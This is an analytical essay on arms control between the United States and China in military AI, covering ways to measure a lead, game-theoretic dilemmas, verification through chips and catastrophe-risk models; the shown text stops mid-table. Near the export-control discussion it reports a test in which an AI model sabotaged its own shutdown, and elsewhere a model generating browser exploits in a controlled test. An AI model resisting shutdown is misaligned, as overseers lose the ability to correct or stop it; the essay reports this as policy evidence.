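# Arms control between a leading and a catching-up power in military AI: who has reason to agree, and what agreements need

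## What leading, catching up and arms control mean in military AI

In arms control, rival states agree, by treaty or less formally, to limit what they build, deploy or use against each other. Over the past century, such agreements have set ratios for battleships, limited missile defenses and banned a class of land-based missiles. Governments now have to consider whether similar agreements are possible for military AI, above all between the United States, which has the strongest AI models, and China, whose models trail by some months. The state that is behind often calls for limits, which the leading state often refuses. If the gap is closing, the leading state may become willing to accept limits because it can expect its advantage to shrink. But the closing gap may also tempt the state catching up to break an agreement after signing it.

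That bargain is hard to discuss without clear terms, because people can mean quite different things when they say a country "leads in AI."

### What counts as military AI

Military AI is AI that states use for weapons, targeting, command, intelligence or cyber operations, including general-purpose models used in these ways. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) gives a longer list that includes the routine office work of armed forces. The definition here excludes that work because limits on weapons would hardly affect it.

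An autonomous drone carries its AI on board, whereas earlier drones needed a human to control them by radio. According to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), cheap onboard chips are removing that need and making drones less vulnerable to jamming. Autonomous drones are still physical objects made in factories, so an agreement could limit how many a state has.

A targeting aid is software that finds targets for weapons. In Ukraine, by Ferguson's account, such software analyses satellite images and video from drones, hacked security cameras and mobile phones, and identifies targets almost in real time. The weapon used may be an ordinary artillery shell, and a person may still give the order to fire. Counting targeting aids makes little sense, because what matters is how good the software is. That depends heavily on battlefield data, and Ferguson thinks China is short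 of such data because it has not fought a war since 1979.

A general-purpose model becomes military only when someone uses it for military purposes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes a controlled test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached a web browser's users and produced attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The same model also writes ordinary code for customers, so limiting it would restrict a commercial product. That is much more to ask of a state than a limit on drones.

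### Three ways to measure a lead

The leader is the state ahead in the capability that an agreement would limit. The follower is behind in that capability and closing the gap. Being ahead can mean three things.

Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Most published figures on the US-Chinese gap are calendar lags, and most of them compare "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with "closed" models, which stay on the developer's servers. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each major open-weight model and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93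 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

Cyber capability is closer to military use than a general score, and there the lag looks longer.

- In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. Its figure for an earlier generation of models had been six to ten months.
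- In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached the estimate in the title for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public.
- CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, gave no figure in months but judged GLM-5.3's predecessor significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

For AI models in general, Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), gives the American laboratories a lead of six to nine months. The estimates therefore range from three to nine months, and those closest to military use are around six. All of them concern commercial models, not the systems either army has in service, and laboratories may have stronger models in private, as Raschka notes.

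Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It equals the calendar lag only if the follower moves at the pace the leader did, and a follower half as fast needs twice as long. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that ratio, a follower with a 93-day lag would need about six months to catch up. But if the leader were moving at nearly twice the follower's pace, the lag would be growing, and AISI found it shrinking. Followers presumably gain something from seeing what leaders have already done. Parrack also allows that a rival could close much of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights or training its own model on the outputs of a better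 one.

Computing power is harder to copy. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's data center directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. If it kept growing at that rate, it would take about six years to reach Colossus 2's current size. This calculation doesn't forecast China's total computing power, since China can also build elsewhere.

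The national figures still show an American lead in computing power. Parrack puts it at about nine to one and Wang at roughly seven to one. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up while American export controls hold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

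The last measure is advantage in fielded forces, meaning what each side's units have and can use today. For software, this depends on computing power, because a state can run only as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Parrack argues that even with models of equal quality, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers, including in cyber defense. A three-month lag in models is therefore weak evidence of who would win a contest between large numbers of them. For drones, the limit is how many a state's factories can produce.

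### Behind in models, ahead in drones

China's position in drones is a good test of these definitions. In October 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, summarizing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance program aims to buy about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027. Chinese industry could quickly raise its output to 500,000 a month, at which rate it would match the entire American purchase in about two weeks. Eleven companies shared the first American orders, for 30,000 drones within five months, and by mid-September three of them had delivered in full. In July the Pentagon official in charge of building up the industry had conceded, in Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026), that the effort was in its earliest and hardest phase.

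These figures count drones produced, not forces in the field. Ferguson's much larger number for China, 8 to 15 million drones this year, appears to rest on statistics about DJI, which makes civilian drones. Ferguson also credits China with the lead in software for controlling swarms, but the evidence is largely aerial displays, some with more than 30,000 drones, flown without enemy fire. Still, a country that already makes drones by the million has less far to go than one building the industry from very little.

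Which state leads depends on what the agreement would limit. China leads in the number of armed drones, and the United States leads in the computing power used to train new models. For a rule that no drone may select a human target by itself, the relevant capability is onboard autonomy, and factory output and model scores are not enough to determine who is ahead in that. If a package covered both drones and computing, each state would lead in one half of it, which would at least give them something to trade.

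A follower must be closing the gap as well as behind. On AISI's figures, China meets both conditions in models. In computing power it is behind, but it is not clear that it is catching up, since Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far below Colossus 2 until at least 2028. The United States is also behind in drones, and it is not clear that it is catching up there. An argument that assumes the rival is catching up anyway may therefore hold for an agreement about models but fail for one about chips.

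### From hotlines to a freeze

Possible agreements differ in how much they restrict each side. The mildest set up notifications and hotlines, which let each side tell the other about accidents or ask about what it is seeing. A leader gives up little by agreeing to these, though it may have to report an embarrassing failure. One example is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. Lonergan points out that it would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and that it comes without verification or enforcement.

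Lonergan therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. Arms control requires a state that complies to give up something it could otherwise build, deploy or use. A hotline may be useful in a crisis, but it is not arms control because it doesn't require a state to give up anything of this kind.

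Rules of use only just pass this test. They restrict what a state does with a system but not what it owns. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up very little if neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. A rule for conventional weapons could require states to give up more. Ferguson argues that only AI can react fast enough to stop an attack by 10,000 drones. If he is right, the state with the best automated defenses would lose the most from a requirement that a person approve every shot.

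Ceilings limit numbers or capability directly, and what each side gives up depends on where the parties set them. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of why states negotiate limits, distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage, which people tend to forget. A state can seek a ceiling that binds its rival more tightly than itself, as the United States and Britain did between the world wars when they held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. An unequal ceiling like that preserves a lead, whereas an equal one removes it, at least in the weapons or capability it limits.

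The most discussed ceiling for AI is a cap on the computing power used for research. Parrack, who considers a slowdown by the United States rather than a treaty, thinks the leader could give up its faster research and still keep its larger deployment. If China has 1 unit of computing power and spends half of it on research, and the United States has 9 units, the United States could match China's research with 0.5 and have 8.5 left to run AI in the economy and the military. That is 17 times China's remaining 0.5. This works only while the nine-to-one ratio lasts and the cap doesn't apply to deployment. A follower would have good reason to object to a cap that exempts deployment.

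How much a leader gives up in a freeze depends on the form the freeze takes. If each side stops where it is, the leader keeps its present lead and loses only the chance to widen it, so the follower has more reason to object. If instead neither side may go beyond the leader's present level, the follower can still catch up, and the lead lasts only as long as that takes, which might be months for AI models. A leader could reasonably prefer the first kind of freeze to an equal ceiling, even though it stops more activity.

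### Two dilemmas

Even where both states would be better off with limits, they may fail to get them for two different reasons. In the tables below, states A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or build. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
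| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A is certain that B will restrain itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by building. If A is certain that B will build, A gets 1 by restraining itself and 2 by building. Building is better by one point either way, so both build and get 2 each, although both would prefer 3.

The second table is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The only change is that the payoff for building alone falls below the payoff for joint restraint.

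| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A wants to restrain itself if B does and to build if B builds, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is worth more when p is greater than one half. Two states that both want mutual restraint can still race if each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will restrain itself.

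Verification, meaning any reliable way to see whether the other side complies, affects p. In the trust dilemma that is enough, because neither state has a reason to build once each can see in time that the other is holding back. It is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where A gains a point by building even if perfect inspection raises p to 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs a penalty for cheating, and verification matters because it lets the other side know when to impose one. If inspectors catch a breach with probability d and the penalty takes F points from the cheater, cheating leaves a state worse off once d × F exceeds the one point it gains. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed two points. The most obvious penalty is that the other side starts building too, so the cheater gets 4 points until somebody notices and 2 from then on, instead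 of 3 throughout. That deters a state that expects to be caught early and cares about the years afterward, but it does much less to deter one that expects the breach to be decisive before anyone can respond.

Which table fits military AI is disputed and probably depends on the capability. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma. A state that built it alone would risk a preventive attack by its rivals and losing control of the system, so winning the race would be worse than having no race. They assume, rather than argue, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The same case is hard to make for drones or targeting software, because a state with better ones than its rival gains an advantage mostly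 without those dangers. That looks like the first table.

Both tables also treat the two states as alike, although one leads and the other follows. A leader confident of winning may prefer the race to joint restraint. Its payoffs would then fit neither table, and no amount of inspection or punishment would give it a reason to sign.

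## The argument that a leader has no reason to bind itself

A state that expects to win a race has no obvious reason to stop it, and several American defense analysts have built a case against AI arms control on that thought. The fullest statement comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank skeptical of arms control, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Their case comes down to five premises:

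1. Equal limits cost the leader more, because it gives up an advantage.
2. The follower asks for limits because it is behind, and it gains from slowing the leader.
3. The follower will cheat, while law and public scrutiny hold the leader to its word.
4. Nobody can check whether a state is complying with limits on AI.
5. The leader can keep its lead alone, by denying the follower chips and tools and by moving faster.

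An older argument underlies them. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray held that arms control fails between political adversaries. Rivals hostile enough to need limits won't accept any that matter, and states friendly enough to agree easily have no need to. Trachtenberg (2025) applies this to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order while China and Russia want to replace it, so they have no common idea of stability to write into a treaty.

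Hostile states can still agree on arms control, though hostility narrows the terms they can accept. If Gray were right, no terms could work and the five premises would hardly matter. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Washington and Moscow negotiated the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers (the INF Treaty) while relations were tense. A defender of Gray could answer that Soviet politics was already changing, and Egel and Vaynman themselves say that Soviet leaders had become less worried about secrecy by then. But Gray's claim that arms control is either impossible or unnecessary also overlooks a common case, in which two hostile states both want to avoid an accidental war or to pay less for the same military balance.

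### What equal limits cost

Dodge and Hochberg expect regulation to hurt the United States disproportionately, because China would try to speed up while everyone else slowed down. Even if nobody cheats, a limit that stops both states at the same level is unequal when only the leader could soon have passed it, because the other state gives up nothing at first.

Some limits would preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has nine units of computing power and the follower has one, which is roughly the present ratio. Capping each side at one unit would erase the lead, but halving both sides' computing power would leave 4.5 units against 0.5, the same nine-to-one ratio at half the expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost, so the wish to stay ahead can't by itself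 rule out a deal. They attribute the rarity of such deals mainly to the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing secrets.

A leader could spend less by agreeing to limits that keep it ahead at a lower level of arms, but this reason to agree is weaker for AI than for missiles. Missiles earn no income, so a state that builds fewer of them saves money. Companies buy AI chips mostly to make a profit, so a government that capped those purchases would give up economic growth as well as military power. Limiting general-purpose models could therefore cost the leader more than racing, even if it stayed ahead. Armed drones and targeting software are more like missiles, so limiting them would save money.

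A follower also has to accept the terms, and one that expects to close the gap will not agree to stay behind permanently unless it gets something in return. Egel and Vaynman urge Washington to consider asymmetric deals and to offer to negotiate over things it has treated as non-negotiable, such as missile defense. In military AI, a deal might exchange limits on American computing power for limits on Chinese drones. The leader would still give up an advantage, but it would receive a concession for it.

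### What the follower's motive shows

In July 2025, days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China released a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see these moves as an attempt to set the rules, speed the flow of technology to China and delay the leader. They argue that Beijing wants limits partly because it intends to cheat and partly because it knows it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them.

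They may well be right that the follower wants to limit the arms in which the leader is ahead. This motive is ordinary. According to research that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States in the Cold War favored limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. But the follower's motive doesn't show that a deal would harm the leader. That would follow only if the leader lost whatever the follower gained, which isn't the case where both would suffer from the same accident. The motive does suggest that the follower's first draft will favor the follower, so the leader should bring its own draft.

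Accounts of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, differ widely. In Trachtenberg's account, Moscow used it to hold back American technology in a field where the Soviets lagged, and the largest Soviet buildup of missiles aimed at American forces came afterward. *The Purposes of Arms Control* credits the treaty's creators and supporters with advancing disarmament, stability and advantage together. Both accounts could be true, since each government may have gained an edge in something different. The timing of the Soviet buildup is also weaker evidence than Trachtenberg suggests, because without the treaty Moscow might have built as many missiles, or more, to overwhelm American defenses.

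A leader's refusal to negotiate is also weak evidence that it has no reason to bind itself. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, explains that a government that looks eager for a deal invites its rival to demand political concessions in return, so officials who want one have reason to hide it. Weisiger adds that political leaders in the main powers have not yet seen the lack of an agreement as harmful enough to worry them. In the Cold War, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make them worry. A leading power may therefore refuse to negotiate as a bargaining tactic, or because nothing has frightened it yet, even when some deal would serve it.

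### Cheating and the rule of law

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American law more or less makes companies and agencies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party can make sure that Chinese ones don't. Dodge (2026) writes in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles from the day it was signed, and that the Soviet Union broke or stretched one agreement after another. The United States, by contrast, has stopped testing nuclear warheads in line with a test-ban treaty that its Senate rejected. Dodge also argues that democracies are slow to react to violations, because a government that has praised a treaty doesn't want to tell voters that the treaty has failed.

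Much of this argument is sound, and a leader would be foolish to assume that an authoritarian follower will comply. Egel and Vaynman favor arms control, but they list Soviet violations, including a forbidden missile, encrypted test data and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. For China, the relevant example is the 2015 agreement with Washington on cybersecurity. Stokes and Remler (2026) argue for talks in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, but they call Beijing's record of keeping such commitments poor.

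The contrast between democracies and autocracies is harder to establish. Dodge lists violations, but that can't show how often authoritarian states keep their agreements. Some of the cases are also weak. Dodge says Germany built beyond the limits of the Washington naval treaty, which Germany never signed. The victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany after its defeat, so it is a poor guide to agreements that both sides choose.

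The law also binds the leader less firmly than the premise requires, because a leader can openly withdraw from a treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. It later left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which let the parties fly over each other's territory, and cited Russian violations both times. How much cheating harms a leader therefore depends on how much the cheater gains before the leader finds out and responds. That gain might be small with missiles, but it could be large with AI if a few months are enough to change who is ahead.

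Known cheating has not always prevented useful agreements either. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States and the Soviet Union began the talks that led to the INF and START I treaties while earlier Soviet violations were unresolved, and that Moscow didn't address those violations until 1989. An agreement can be worth keeping even if the other side cheats. Open Skies flights gave the United States information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, and information gathered under a treaty is easier to share because it doesn't reveal intelligence sources.

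Dodge partly accepts this by proposing conditions for signing a treaty. Every American negotiation should have a "red team" to attack the negotiators' assumptions, and Congress should demand a list of likely violations and the consequences for each. Dodge still thinks the United States would probably be safer without treaties of the kind it has usually made.

### What anyone can check

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states so rarely limit arms, because a state can always prove its compliance by allowing inspections. If they are right, the worry about cheating is only as strong as the claim that inspections wouldn't help. Dodge and Hochberg say without qualification that inspections wouldn't help with AI. They argue that one model might do legal work, write scam emails and help design a protein in a single day, and an inspector would find the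 same equipment each time. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity.

Those who doubt that an AI agreement could be verified are largely right about models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates trained models as hard for outsiders to detect and measure, but computing power as easy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which can be counted, and they usually sit in a large data center that draws a lot of power.

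Advanced AI chips come from very few places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips used in AI at about 90%. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest circuits. The paper describes monitoring production as "quite feasible" but acknowledges that China is building its own supply chain.

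Counting a state's chips shows what it could do with them, which is enough for some agreements but not others. It would help enforce a cap on very large training runs, but not a rule that no drone may pick a human target by itself, because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, an autonomous weapon can look and behave from outside exactly like one that a person controls. Chip counts also miss small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, and a specialized military model might need no more. Satellites can miss or misidentify AI data centers, because most large data centers hold general-purpose machines and a determined state could put an AI data center underground, at extra expense.

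Dodge and Hochberg overstate the case when they say nobody can check any of this, but they are right about several of the limits that would matter most on a battlefield.

### Denying chips and moving faster

Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls instead of a treaty, covering everything that goes into AI, from chips and cloud services to software and skilled people. The present controls date from October 2022. Allen (2022), in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, describes four linked barriers, each of which closes a way around the one before. The United States cut China off from the most powerful AI chips, then from the American software for designing such chips, the machines for making them and the components for building those machines. The chip rule used a fixed performance threshold so that the gap between China and the rest of the world would widen as chips improved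 elsewhere.

The government has since extended export controls beyond hardware. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a framework published in January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration withdrew the framework but kept the legal authority behind it. A later letter required Anthropic to get a license before supplying its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere.

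Buyers can get around these controls. In 2015 the United States barred Intel from selling high-end chips to China's National University of Defense Technology, but Allen reports that the university got the banned chips through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers whose destination had been disguised, and that at least eleven Chinese organizations sought restricted chips through cloud services.

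The leaks were still making news in November 2026. Yang (2026) reported on one set of buyers in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Fifteen security and AI specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Their request doesn't establish that it had. The Commerce Department began to require licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from using data centers there remotely (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), more than four years after the first controls.

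Still, export controls can stop most chips even if some get through. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a judgment that most assessments find the diversion relatively small. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei's production capacity will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. The controls seem to have helped the United States keep a very large lead in computing power, but they have not produced a comparable lead in models, where China trails by months.

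A leader deciding whether to negotiate now needs to know how long denial can last. Dodge and Hochberg write that independent estimates put the "half-life" of the chokepoints at five to ten years, and that good policy could achieve the longer figure. Taken literally, this means that the controls would lose half their effect between October 2027 and October 2032, if the period began in October 2022.

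The sources for the estimate don't support it. Dodge and Hochberg cite four works and give no page numbers.

- Allen's paper contains no such estimate. The nearest thing in it is an eight-year gap: Intel began mass-producing 14-nanometer chips in 2014, and China's SMIC did so in 2022. That is a calendar lag, and it doesn't tell us how long the controls will work.
- Sastry and colleagues conclude that progress in hardware and software will erode such controls over time, without saying how fast.
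- RAND (2024) studies how to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, which is a different subject.
- The last is Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry.

Dodge and Hochberg also disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing the figure, using ideas from its conversation with one of them. The estimate of five to ten years is a guess for now, though it may be about right.

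Better-sourced assessments of the same question differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one expert who places Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in key segments and another who finds Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War controls had much effect on Soviet technology.

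Denial can also strengthen the rival's industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic model in which controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, and controls that are too loose let evasion continue. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, by an estimate Allen quotes. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Nvidia's share of a similar market at 55% in 2025 and Chinese makers' share at 41%. Chinese chipmakers therefore now have customers and revenue that used to go to Nvidia. The figures don't show that China has replaced what it lost, because a ban on American sales should lower Nvidia's share in any case.

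The leader also can't really do this alone. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, and Allen thought in 2022 that the controls would need help from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Dodge and Hochberg call their policy unilateral but also want pressure on American allies, which amounts to holding a coalition together for years.

The claim that the leader can deny chips to China is also in some tension with the claim that nobody can check an agreement about them. The two are partly compatible, since the United States can stop a sale in Taiwan without knowing what goes on inside a Chinese data center. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that export controls and chip registries both depend on the fact that very few companies can make advanced chips. As China builds its own supply chain, denying chips and counting them will both get harder. If the leader waits for its export controls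 to fail before it negotiates, it may also have lost its best means of verification.

Moving faster, the other half of the plan, also has limits. A rival may copy the new capability, as happened after the United States declined to limit multiple-warhead missiles while it was ahead in them. Speed also doesn't prevent failures that would hurt the leader too. Dodge and Hochberg report a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it. They take this as a reason to control the spread of such systems, but it is also a reason for the leader to worry about its own.

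A government can deny a rival chips and negotiate with it at the same time. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended both narrow measures to constrain China's military AI and talks on confidence-building measures.

### No agreement at all, or no ceiling for now

People use the five premises to support two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The stronger is that the leader should make no agreement of any kind. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this when they call multilateral AI governance a diversion at best and in reality "an attack vector". The weaker is that the leader should accept no ceiling or freeze on a capability while it is well ahead in it.

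The strong conclusion also covers agreements that limit nothing, and Stokes and Remler give a reason to doubt it there. They argue that talks can serve the leader without constraining what it builds. Each side could learn to tell the other's accidents from its attacks, for example when an autonomous ship collides with a foreign one or an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. American diplomats could also warn China how the United States would respond to particular acts. Stokes and Remler think the United States can take part without much risk because it is ahead, having used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran while China's military AI is untested. They claim only modest benefits, and Weisiger notes that the more Americans emphasize a hotline, the more useful it becomes for Beijing to leave it unanswered. But the United States would not lose its lead over an unanswered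 call. Trachtenberg, though pessimistic, also supports regular discussions as long as they don't become negotiations.

| Premise | For "no agreement of any kind" | For "no ceiling or freeze while well ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal limits cost the leader more | Must hold even for agreements that limit nothing | Must hold for the ceiling on offer |
| 2. The follower wants limits because it is behind | Must mean that every deal harms the leader | Not needed |
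| 3. The follower will cheat | Must make even a hotline harmful | Not needed, though it adds to the case |
| 4. Nobody can check compliance | Must hold for every kind of limit | Not needed, though it adds to the case |
| 5. The leader can keep its lead alone | Must hold indefinitely, and the lead must be all the leader cares about | Must hold for as long as the leader means to wait |

The weaker conclusion does not depend on the claims about cheating and verification, because if a leader would lose from a ceiling that was kept perfectly, it does not matter whether its rival would cheat. The conclusion holds if the leader would lose more from the ceiling than it gains and if its lead will last. Both conditions probably hold today for a cap that would bring American computing power down to China's level. The second is much less secure for models, where the lead is three to nine months. China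 is ahead in the number of armed drones, so there the argument applies to China.

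## When a shared danger gives the leader a reason to agree

A leader that expects to win a race may still want to call it off if the race could hurt the winner too. A weapon built in a hurry could attack the wrong target. Automated forces on both sides could react to each other and start a war that neither government wanted. In the worst case, the builders of a very capable system could lose control of it. None of these dangers depends on whether the follower catches up, so they could give even a leader with a secure lead a reason to agree.

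### What racing is worth to the leader

Suppose, to keep things simple, that losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are each worth zero to the leader. Then

value of racing = (chance of no catastrophe) × (chance of winning) × (value of winning).

The leader's no-deal value is what it expects to get without an agreement. The leader stays out if that exceeds the value of the deal.

Suppose a leader has an 80% chance of winning and values a win at 1.5 and a deal at 1. If racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the leader joins the deal. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, so the leader stays out. Racing and the deal are worth the same when the chance of catastrophe is about 17%.

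The formula comes from *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of AI chips with built-in devices that could prove how their owners use them. They correctly conclude that, given plausible values, even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might gain by joining an agreement. But their main example, which assumes that a win is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, is borderline, because at exactly 1.5 and 10% the leader stays out.

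Both numbers are judgments. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous and could also lead to a war between great powers. The 1.5 is a compromise between a state that always wanted more territory and resources, which might value a win at 2 to 10 times the deal, and one that mainly wanted to keep what it has, which might put it near 1. At 2, our leader would join only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 37.5%. At 1.2, it would join even with no chance of catastrophe, because a one-in-five chance of losing would be enough to deter it from racing.

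Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leader still prefers to race, the follower could offer concessions. In the 10% example, a concession worth slightly more than 0.08 to the leader would be enough. The follower would still be better off than racing, because with a 20% chance of winning it expects only 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.27 from the race, against 1 from an equal deal.

Two of the simplifications may make joining look more attractive than it is. First, defeat counts as zero, although Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is worth 0.3, racing at a 20% risk of catastrophe is worth 0.8 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is slightly more than the deal's value of 1, so the leader stays out. Second, the deal is assumed to remove the danger completely. If a 10% chance of catastrophe remained, the deal would be worth 0.9, less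 than the 0.96 from racing when defeat counts as zero. The leader's choice therefore depends on how much of the danger an agreement would remove, as well as on how large the danger is.

### How the size of the gap changes the choice

The chance of winning depends on how far ahead the leader is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. It has five variables:

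- The capability gap is zero at parity. The wider it is, the likelier the leader is to win if both states make the same choice.
- Uncertainty is how easily the state that is behind can win anyway. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
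- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so if the loser gets nothing, C = 1 means that catastrophe is as much worse than losing as losing is worse than winning.
- The safety level depends on the winner's choice. A winner that paused causes no catastrophe, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one.

There are four possible outcomes. Both states may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the follower races. In the fourth, a trust dilemma, the result depends on what each state expects the other to do.

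The paper's appendix derives how large C must be before a state pauses. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, W the winner's advantage, s the safety level of a racing state and σ the uncertainty. B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. If the rival pauses, a state pauses too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

If the rival races, the state pauses only when

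C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

With s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, these thresholds are roughly 5.2q − 1 and 19.7q − 1. The table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome.

| Gap | Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
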